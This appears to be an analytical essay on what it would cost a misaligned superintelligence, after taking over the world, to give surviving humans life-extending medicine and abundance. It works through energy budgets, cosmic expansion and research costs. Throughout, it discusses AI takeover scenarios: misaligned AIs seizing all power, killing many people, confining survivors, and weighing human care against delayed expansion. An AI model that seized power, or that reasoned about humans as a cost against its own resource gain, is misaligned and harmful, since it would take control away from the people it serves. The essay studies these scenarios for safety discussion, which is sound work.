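# What it would cost a superintelligence to give surviving humans advanced medicine and abundance

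## The question and how the cost is measured

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. These writers most fear a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. People have argued for years about whether humans would survive one, but they have given much less attention to how the survivors would live and what would happen when they fell ill.

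In this scenario, an AI has taken over and humans are still alive. The question is what it would cost the AI to look after them. Sparing means leaving living humans alive, without necessarily doing more for them. Care means sparing them and also providing advanced medicine, life extension and material plenty. For a round number, suppose there are ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive now.

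An AI could spare humans while giving them little beyond survival. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run their minds as software (uploading). The essay estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach. It gives no figure for medicine or comfort.

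Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gave a low probability to a future in which humans survive but stay "shackled forever to a low tech level". A commenter replied that an AI could also avoid that outcome using few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes a little further, claiming that once an AI has a strong enough advantage over humanity, it can secure both human survival and flourishing with few resources, provided it has some concern for humans. Neither claim includes a figure for medicine or abundance, so an estimate of the total resources needed has to start from physical constants and stated assumptions.

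### Cost, share and willingness to pay

"Cheap" can mean three things, and people often conflate them when arguing about AI takeover. The absolute cost of care is the energy, material and time it uses. The resource share is that cost divided by all the resources the AI could ever use. Willingness to pay is the most the AI would give up to provide care. Care could take an enormous amount of resources by human standards but only a tiny share of the AI's, and even that share could be more than the AI would give up.

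The human body is a handy unit for the first two. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the body's power use at 100 watts. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a body uses about 3.2 billion joules in a year (about 32 million seconds). Powers of ten make such large numbers easier to read. The exponent counts the zeros, so 100 watts is 10² watts and ten billion people is 10¹⁰ people. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so ten billion bodies run on 10² × 10¹⁰ = 10¹² watts, or a trillion watts. Dividing means subtracting the exponents, so one person's body uses 10² ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻¹⁰ of that total, or one part in ten billion.

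The 10¹² watts cover only the energy that living bodies burn. Growing food, heating homes and running hospitals take additional energy. But a rough estimate is still useful when the quantities being compared differ by many powers of ten. If the AI's resources exceed what care requires by fifteen powers of ten, an error of a factor of thirty in the estimate makes little difference.

Willingness to pay needs separate treatment, because arithmetic about energy cannot settle it. Write C for the absolute cost of care, R for everything the AI could ever use, and w for the largest fraction of R that it would give up to provide care. The AI pays when

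C/R ≤ w.

A bigger universe increases R, which shrinks the left side but does not by itself raise the right side. The hard case is a maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected value by its own goals. If those goals give human welfare no weight and providing care brings the AI nothing else it values, then w is zero and the AI would not accept any positive cost, however small.

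Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that killing humans would gain an AI perhaps a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. He argued, partly from what human societies spend on things they hardly care about, that even a tiny preference about human survival would then decide whether the AI spared humans. Yudkowsky uses a similar fraction but holds that even a tiny loss still counts, and that an AI with no interest in Earth would not give up even the small share of sunlight that falls on it.

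### What survival is worth without the medicine

For survivors, the main difference between being spared and being cared for is how long they live. The figures for this difference come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which examines when launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today.

Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person can expect to live about another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400.

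Now suppose that a launch carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The strength of the assumed medicine produces nearly all of that figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

In the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, and that he picked the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. The calculation shows only that, under its assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%.

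The 97% is a probability of extinction, not misalignment. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, "plausibly as high as ...", because it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

That last step also depends on the simple model's assumption that everyone who lives through the launch goes on to enjoy the 1,400 years. This is a natural assumption about an AI that does what its developers wanted, but it does not follow for a misaligned AI that has merely left people alive. It is open to doubt even with humans in charge. One reader of the forum version asked why everybody should get the longer life, and imagined a world in which only some 3,000 billionaires do. Their extra 1,360 years each would raise the average lifespan of eight billion people by less than five hours.

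A small extension of the model makes the missing premise visible. The extension, and every figure derived from it below, is an addition to Bostrom's paper and does not appear there. Suppose that misalignment is certain. Let s be the chance that a given person survives the takeover, and m the chance that survivors then get the medicine. A survivor has 40 years without it and 1,400 with it, which averages out at 40 + 1,360m. Before the launch, then, a person can expect

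s(40 + 1,360m)

years, and the launch is a gain in life expectancy only if this exceeds 40.

The best available guess for s comes from a Redwood Research essay, which estimates that about half of all living people would die in a takeover, averaged across the ways it might go. This combines a 25% chance of extinction with the deaths of around 35% of people in the other cases. The essay describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so s = 0.5 is mostly a placeholder.

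With s at 0.5, m has to exceed 1/34, or about 3%. At m = 0 a person can expect 20 years, half of what they had before, and only certain survival would bring the figure back to 40. Survival without the medicine can therefore limit the loss, but any gain has to come from the medicine.

The required m climbs quickly as survival becomes less likely:

| Chance of surviving the takeover (s) | Chance of medicine needed to break even (m) |
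|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 26% |
| Below 2.9% | No chance is high enough |

The 3% bar rests on generous assumptions. It assumes that survivors without care still get their 40 years, which would require food, clean water and hospitals much like today's. If life in the shelter lasts 20 years on average, the bar rises from 2.9% to 4.3%. It also assumes that treatment starts on the first day. At the 2.5% annual death rate that Bostrom uses for the present world, more than a fifth of the survivors would die during a ten-year wait, and the bar would be 3.8%.

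These corrections are modest, and the result depends far more on how good the medicine is. If it cures many diseases but doesn't slow aging, treated survivors might expect to live 60 more years. At s = 0.5, even guaranteed treatment would then give a person an expectation of 30 years, ten fewer than without superintelligence. To break even at those odds, medicine has to at least double the remaining lifespan of everyone who survives. The case therefore depends on life extension, because present-day health care would not be enough, however well run.

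Impatience matters even more. In later models Bostrom discounts the future, so that a year of life counts for less the further off it is, with 3% a year as the middle setting. At that rate the 40 expected years are worth about 18 years of life now, and the 1,400 are worth only about 33. Somebody who discounts like this and has an even chance of surviving would lose by the launch even if every survivor were sure of the medicine, because half of 33 is less than 18. The gamble can become worthwhile again if care also makes life better. One of Bostrom's cases treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now. If that applies only to the survivors who receive care, and the others stay at today's quality of life, the break-even m at s = 0.5 is about 39%. Material abundance therefore matters a great deal to an impatient person, and the break-even m of 3% applies only to people who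 value a year in the thirtieth century as much as next year.

Bostrom's paper does not estimate m. He sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", including trade between superintelligences, though people have suggested such trade as one reason a misaligned AI might treat humans well. He also does not count future generations, and he says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

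Critics doubt that such caveats are enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people care about more than their own future well-being, that many care about future generations, and that the paper does not address consent. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a momentous step. This is a strong objection to using the life-expectancy sum to decide whether to build superintelligence, but it does not apply to the narrower use here, which is to compare two fates for people already living under an AI they did not choose. On Bostrom's undiscounted figures, a survivor who gets the medicine can expect 35 times as many years as one who does not.

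## The total resources a superintelligence could command

To calculate what share of its resources an AI would need to care for humans, we need a value for R, the total resources it could ever use. Possible values range from the power humanity uses today to the starlight of every galaxy a probe could still reach, which is about 10^33 times greater.

### From today's power use to the Sun's output

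The smallest sensible estimate of a superintelligence's resources is humanity's own power supply, since an AI that had just taken over would control little else. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that supply at about 12 trillion watts. The calculations below assume a higher round figure of 20 trillion watts (2 × 10¹³). Ten billion human bodies would together use 10¹² watts, or 5% of that.

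Sunlight is the next step up. It spreads evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance d it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². Its share of the light is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or less than a billionth. This share is (r/2d)², where Yudkowsky gives Earth's radius r as 6.4 × 10⁶ meters and its distance from the Sun d as 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, 8,500 times the power humanity uses.

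To capture the rest, an AI would need a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg described how to build one from the planet Mercury. Automated machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. Other machines there turn it into collectors, which beam energy back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

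The 31-year figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Construction is fast because finished collectors power the building of more collectors, and a less efficient version would still finish after a modest number of extra cycles. The design does need machinery that can build more machinery without human help. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines will eventually manage this, which seems a fair assumption about a superintelligence.

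The two larger figures in this table come from Ord. The last column shows the share that the 10¹² watts for human bodies would take, though care as a whole would use more.

| What the AI holds | Power in watts | Share taken by 10¹² watts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present supply | 2 × 10¹³ | 5% |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
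| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵ |

### Stores of matter

An AI could also run short of matter, which it would need for building and could use as fuel. We can calculate the masses of Earth and the Sun from Newton's law of gravity. Earth's mass is gr²/G, or about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, where g is the gravitational acceleration at Earth's surface (9.8 meters per second squared), r is Earth's radius, and G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units). The Sun's mass is 4π²d³/(GT²), or about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, where d is Earth's distance from the Sun and T is the length of the year in seconds. Standard astronomical tables put the other seven planets at about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms together, most of it in Jupiter.

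An AI that left Earth alone would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but about 0.2% of the mass of the planets and roughly half the mass of the rocky ones. Whether losing that mass matters depends on what the AI would build and whether it could mine the Sun. If it could, Earth would be only about three millionths of the total mass available.

Matter could also supply far more energy than stars release as light. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, while matter spiraling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Releasing 5.7% of the Sun's mass this way would yield about 10⁴⁶ joules, enough to match the Sun's present output for some 850 billion years, though nobody knows how to do this on such a scale.

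Ord puts the total mass of the reachable universe at about 10⁵³ kilograms, counting energy as mass. Around 69% of it is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that accelerates the expansion of space. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to use. That leaves roughly 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, still 3 × 10²⁰ times the mass of the Sun.

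### How expansion limits what an AI can reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding faster and faster. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighboring galaxies together in the Local Group, but nearly everything beyond it is moving away. Because of this expansion, a probe sent to a galaxy past a certain distance will never arrive, even at the speed of light.

Ord estimates that the farthest galaxies still within reach are now 16.5 billion light-years away. Telescopes can detect objects that are now up to 46.4 billion light-years away, because the light set out when they were closer. Under 5% of the galaxies in that observable region are still within reach.

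Ord counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg have fewer, and their number depends heavily on how fast the probes leave:

| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion |

Two assumptions explain nearly all of the gap between 4.13 billion and 20 billion galaxies. Ord calculates the limit for light, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes start slightly slower and lose speed as they coast, so Ord's region has about 1.9 times the volume. Ord also uses a later estimate of galaxy density, which is about 2.4 times Armstrong and Sandberg's because theirs covers only bright galaxies. Together these differences give a factor of about 4.5, close to the actual ratio of 4.2 before Ord rounds 17.5 billion up to 20 billion. Many of the additional galaxies are probably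 small and dim, so the two estimates are closer in usable resources than in number of galaxies.

The number of galaxies a superintelligence could reach depends heavily on how fast its probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light would reach less than 3% as many galaxies as probes launched at 99%, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Probes that stopped to refuel could keep up their average speed. Ord notes that their range would then be proportional to their speed, and the volume they could reach to the cube of their speed. At half the speed of light they could reach an eighth of the volume reachable at light speed, and at a tenth they could reach a thousandth.

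Lack of energy is unlikely to stop a superintelligence from sending probes to other galaxies. The most energy-intensive of Armstrong and Sandberg's main designs sends two fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed, and a finished Dyson swarm could power all the launches in six hours. That figure assumes each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself on arrival. With a 500-ton machine, their upper limit, the swarm would need 11,400 years to power the same launches.

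Dust could be a more serious problem, because a speck can destroy a probe at these speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg write that if large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, getting beyond the Local Group would become problematic. R would then shrink to 55 galaxies, a few billionths of Ord's count.

### The loss from a year of waiting

The limit of 16.5 billion light-years moves inward by about one light-year every year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a small fractional loss of radius produces three times that fractional loss of volume:

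3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Call that rate L:

L = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

The rate is nearly the same for any travel speed above about 2% of the speed of light, because slower probes reach a smaller region that shrinks in the same proportion. For moderate delays, multiplying L by the number of years is accurate enough. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, a billion years around 20%, and 10 billion years about 80%. The 11,400-year launch would lose only about two millionths of them.

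These fractions are tiny, but the energy they represent is far more than humans need. If an AI gave up Earth's sunlight for as long as the Sun shines, it would lose about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe. At the rate L, it would lose the same amount by delaying its departure by less than a trillionth of a second. If an AI intends to spread across galaxies, any delay from caring for humans will almost certainly lose it more energy than the care itself uses.

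Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known early estimate of how many potential human lives are lost through delay. It covers the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which Bostrom assumes contains 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ per second. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives per second.

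Bostrom concluded that, despite numbers like these, a long delay is worthwhile if it makes settling space more likely. Galaxies last for billions of years, so for someone trying to maximize the number of good lives, cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures support the same conclusion, since waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume. The reasoning was about human choices, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount.

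Bostrom's estimate and L also measure different losses. The estimate covers starlight that goes unused while nobody is there to collect it, and L covers galaxies that become permanently unreachable from Earth. An AI that waited could lose both. A star like the Sun shines for roughly ten billion years, so a year's wait wastes about 10⁻¹⁰ of its lifetime light, which is about 1.5 times L. But if the AI could get energy from matter using black holes, the wasted light would matter little, because the Sun converts only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass into light each year.

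### Reasons the total could be smaller or larger

All of this depends on how space will expand, and cosmologists have become less sure about that. Weinberg and White (2025), in *Dark Energy*, a review for the standard reference work in particle physics, regard the acceleration of the expansion as well established, but it is an open question whether dark energy is constant, as Ord assumes. They report evidence that it changes over time, at between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations depending on which supernova data one includes. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large about once in 200 tries at the weak end and once in nearly 40,000 at the strong end. They also warn that calibration errors could explain some of the mismatch.

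Dark energy's effect on the expansion of the universe was still an open question in late 2026. In June, Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the finding of acceleration had survived a challenge. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covered the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, which do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse.

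The effect of this on R and L depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. If dark energy is constant, w is −1. Ord explains that any value between −1 and −1/3 still leaves a finite number of reachable galaxies and gives roughly similar results. Above −1/3 the limit disappears, so waiting would no longer put galaxies permanently out of reach. Below −1, space would eventually tear everything apart, and an AI would have much less time. In one of the best-fitting formulas in Weinberg and White's review, w rises, and if the formula held into the future, w would pass −1/3 once distances had grown by about half. But the formula describes past data and isn't reliable that far ahead. For now 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a reasonable working value, and if dark energy is fading, the true loss from delay is probably smaller.

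Other civilizations could also reduce R. Bostrom observes that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it first. Rivals would also increase the fraction of its resources that the AI loses by waiting. Suppose that others, expanding at nearly the speed of light, will meet the AI on every side at 1.65 billion light-years out, a tenth of Ord's radius. The AI's region then has a thousandth of the volume. Each year it waits brings the boundary about half a light-year closer, so it loses 3 × 0.5 / (1.65 × 10⁹), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, of its region. This rough estimate, which ignores cosmic expansion, is between four and five times L.

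Rivals from Earth would be worse, mainly because they might race each other. If ten AIs took over together and split everything equally, each would still hold a tenth of R, a minor reduction on this scale. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group with a head start and fast enough probes could get too far away ever to be caught, and that a dominant power might settle the universe first simply to prevent this. An AI in such a race could lose far more than L by waiting a year, because a competitor might take the galaxies it had meant to claim. L therefore measures the loss from delay only for an AI that has no serious competition.

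Not every AI would want galaxies. If one needed only Earth's sunlight, caring for humans would take at least a few millionths of its resources, and it would lose nothing by waiting to expand. Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI is likely. He argues that companies profit from systems that work tenaciously on hard problems, so training favors tenacity. An unambitious AI might also build an ambitious successor, if that were an easy way to get its work done. And if even one of an AI's many goals always benefits from a little more energy, the whole Sun becomes worth capturing. This last argument seems the strongest, but it requires that none of the AI's other goals hold it back.

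Impatience would limit R even for an ambitious AI. Reaching half of the available galaxies takes up to 30 billion years at the speed of light. An AI that discounted future resources by one part in a million per year would give almost no weight to anything arriving that late. Its R would consist of the Milky Way and perhaps a few neighboring galaxies, and L would barely matter.

An AI might also need its resources in one place. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that a civilization could gather 35% of the reachable mass despite the expansion of space on one set of assumptions, and 7.7% on another, with the rest used up in moving it. This reduces the total by about a factor of ten at most. An AI that instead moved to the nearby Virgo cluster would have around 1,000 galaxies, and could delay the move for tens of billions of years before the cluster was out of reach.

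### The total in the first years after a takeover

On the first day, the AI has power stations, factories and computers that together run on roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, but none of these galaxies. Feeding ten billion people would then take a substantial share of its resources.

The share of power needed for human bodies shrinks quickly if the AI's economy grows. If its power supply starts at 20 trillion watts and doubles every year, it reaches the Sun's full output in about 44 years. The share taken by the 10¹² watts for human bodies falls from 5% to 0.005% after ten years, to a fraction of 5 × 10⁻⁸ after twenty, and to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 44. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project, power would double about every seven months on average.

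Care would therefore take up a much larger share of an AI's current resources than of everything it could ever own. A patient AI would judge by the second share, but how it uses its current resources still affects how much it can eventually own. Power used for hospitals in the first year can't be used to build machines that build more machines, so early care can delay the launch of probes. Each year of delay loses the AI 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe, however little energy the hospitals use.

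## The one-time cost of discovering cures and life extension

An AI would need to discover each cure only once, so the research would cost the same whether the AI had spared a thousand people or ten billion. Making and delivering the treatment costs more with every patient, so that expense belongs to the running cost of care.

For comparison, assume that the world now spends about $300 billion a year on biomedical research and employs about three million people to do it. Either figure could be off by a factor of two or three, depending on what counts as biomedical research. Much of the money pays for skilled labor, which is the expense advanced AI would most obviously reduce.

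### Expert thought at 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to power expert thought. The independent researcher Carl Shulman builds on this fact in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If machines matched the brain's efficiency, an hour of expert thought would take 0.02 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a fifth of a cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Shulman notes that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. One cent of electricity would therefore power five hours of work that now costs at least $500.

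Machines would also work longer hours. A full-time human researcher works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a machine of equal skill running nonstop would do more than four human work-years in a year.

Now suppose that curing the main diseases and halting aging takes ten million of these machines 100 years. That is a billion machine-years, or over four billion human work-years, and today's three million researchers would need nearly 1,500 years to match it. The energy comes to

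10⁷ machines × 20 watts × 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ joules.

The world uses that much energy in about nine hours at its present rate of 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun emits it in less than two billionths of a second. Divided among ten billion survivors, it is about as much energy as each person's body uses in a week.

Present hardware is much less energy-efficient than a brain. Shulman estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip can do about as much computation as a brain, but Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. With cooling and other equipment, 1,000 watts per machine is a more realistic figure for now. The amount of thinking is also a guess, so the table includes much larger values for both power and thinking.

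| Work and power | Energy in joules | Time at present world energy use | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion machine-years at 20 watts | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 hours | 1.7 billionths of a second |
| The same work at 1,000 watts | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18 days | 83 billionths of a second |
| 1,000 times the work at 1,000 watts | 3 × 10²² | 50 years | 83 millionths of a second |
| 1,000 times the work at a million watts | 3 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 years | 0.08 seconds |

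If instead a thousandth of the work were enough, the nine hours in the first row would shrink to about half a minute.

An AI limited to humanity's present power supply could not generate the energy in the last two rows in any useful time, but all four amounts would be trivial for an AI with a Dyson swarm. If the stars of the reachable universe kept shining at their present output for ten billion years, they would release about 10⁶⁴ joules. The first row is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷ of that. The last row is 50 million times larger than the first, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ of the total.

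At today's prices, the chips would cost more than the electricity. Power for the 1,000-watt case would cost about $900 billion, or three years of the assumed spending on biomedical research. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the same work would wear out 200 million chips, worth $6 trillion. An AI that owned the chip factories would not pay Nvidia's prices, but it would still need energy, materials and factory time, all of which are scarcest just after a takeover. The cost of delay includes what the AI would lose by diverting them to medicine so early.

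A more basic doubt is whether more thinking keeps producing more cures. When the interviewer raised diminishing returns, Shulman answered that the argument needs only large numbers of minds as good as the best humans, because doubling the workers and their equipment roughly doubles what an economy produces. This is more convincing for factories than for research, because a second research team adds no new cure if it finds the same one as the first, while a second factory still makes more medicine. Shulman also grants that forecasting the weather a few days further ahead takes exponentially more computing power. If some questions about the human body are like that, and each step forward takes ten times as much thought as the last, then a thousand times as much thought yields only three more steps.

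### Laboratory work, trials and aging

Shulman suggests that solar panels collecting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could supply a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 machines with the power needs of a brain. For ten billion people, that makes 5 × 10¹⁴ machines, which would complete the billion machine-years of computation in about a minute. That computation would almost certainly not produce a cure for aging, because many of the necessary facts are not in any database and have to be measured in cells, animals and people.

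Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, gives rough durations for these measurements in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years, or decades to show long-term effects. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but not when the design of one depends on the result of another.

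Laboratory work uses a modest amount of energy. Suppose each of the ten million machines has a laboratory that draws 10,000 watts for robots, freezers and instruments. Over 100 years the laboratories use 3 × 10²⁰ joules, ten times as much as the machines use for thinking at 1,000 watts each. The world now uses that much energy in six months, and the Sun emits it in less than a millionth of a second.

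Better designs reduce the number of experiments needed. Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, describes a program called Germinal whose proposed antibodies work up to 22% of the time, so a laboratory might screen a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. But laboratories still have to test the candidates. Zimmer (2026) reported that researchers built 285 virus genomes proposed by an AI model, and 16 of them produced working viruses. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, physically testing new proteins takes weeks, whatever software designed them.

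Human trials use even less additional energy, since a patient's body burns the same 100 watts in or out of a trial. They mostly take time, though trials of good drugs take less. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

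The same reasoning applies to aging, up to a point. Suppose 100,000 people aged about 80 take a rejuvenation drug, and 5% of them would otherwise die each year, or about 420 a month. If the drug halves their risk, only about 210 will die each month, a difference that would be obvious within a month or two. A drug that merely slows aging in 30-year-olds is much harder to test, because so few of them would die in the next decade even without it.

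Harms that appear late are even harder to detect. If a treatment causes cancer after fifteen years, a trial that follows a million patients for one year will not reveal it. Amodei guesses that the field most needs a reliable biomarker of aging, a bodily measurement that changes quickly and predicts how long a person will live. Such a biomarker would shorten later trials, but researchers would first have to check that people whose marker improves live longer.

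An AI could give people the treatments it had, watch for problems, and try to fix each one before many people died from it, so it would not need to prove in advance that a treatment works for 1,400 years. Amodei thinks that once people live to 150, medicine may advance fast enough to keep most of them alive as long as they want, though he adds that this may not be biologically possible.

Because people vary, some of the research would have to be repeated for each patient. Doctors can already fit some cancer treatments to the genes of a particular tumor, but Amodei notes that this takes a great deal of expert time. If each of ten billion survivors needed a machine-year of personal research at 1,000 watts, the total would be 3 × 10²⁰ joules, the same as for all the laboratories. The AI could spare that much energy, but the total grows with the number of patients, and the AI would have to do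 more research as bodies changed and children were born.

The AI could save time by using more energy. If it could simulate a human body accurately enough, it might run a forty-year trial in a week. Nobody knows how much computation this would take, or whether anyone could gather the necessary data without doing most of the experiments first. The last row of the table leaves room for a lot of simulation, but the AI would still need that data however much computation it used.

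Nearly all the harm from slow research would fall on the survivors, because many would die before it was finished. The AI need not lose anything by waiting, because it can build and launch probes while a trial runs.

### The 2024 forecast and the evidence since

Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By "powerful" he meant smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies. He argued that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that someone clever enough could make many more. His best example is CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

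He was open to the idea that AI could make a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical that it could make a hundred years of progress in one, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. An AI trying to cure the surviving humans quickly would face the same limits, although it could ignore the rules and paperwork that slow human trials. It could speed up trials further by ignoring participants' safety, but then it would hardly be caring for them.

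Much of the compressed-century forecast concerns diseases, including the elimination of most cancer and the prevention of Alzheimer's. For people deciding whether to risk a takeover, the predicted doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 matters most. Even if the treatment worked fully on adults, someone in their early thirties would have about 117 years left, compared with the 1,400 Bostrom assumed. With a 50% chance of surviving the takeover, they would break even only if survivors had about a 52% chance of receiving the medicine, compared with 3% on Bostrom's figures.

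His five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does bear on parts of it, starting with the cost of using AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of AI ability has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about $0.30 a question to get 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Under 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a drop of about 750-fold, far more than the 47-fold or so that the average rate would produce over 18 months. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another.

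At the average rate, the gap between 1,000 watts and 20 would close in about a year and a half if energy use fell as fast as prices. But prices also fall when companies compete or sell at a loss, so they only partly reflect energy use. The tests also leave out other costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that finished work also needs retries, checking and someone to approve the result, and expected the price of all that to fall much more slowly. This seems right for medicine, where checking a result may require a ten-year trial.

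In September 2026 Anthropic reported an example of AI-led research in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The company used about 950 autonomous copies of its Claude model to search a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20, from viruses that infect bacteria, had an enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles part of CRISPR.

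The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten human work-years. If each agent used 1,000 watts, which is a guess, the electricity cost about $2,000. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) explains why this kind of search suits AI. Ordinary software finds only the features people tell it to look for, so human experts have to examine the results for anything odd. There are too few experts to do this for databases that double every four years.

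Who deserves the credit is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude extensively for his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept unpublished work on these systems in a private account. According to Recul, he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", though he does not claim that the company deliberately took his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's description understates how much people guided the search. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people behind the paper are senior molecular biologists.

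If Mestre is right, the $2,000 figure excludes the cost of some expensive human knowledge, and a university group could already have made the discovery. The search would still be an impressive example of cheap, fast work, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can find what people could not.

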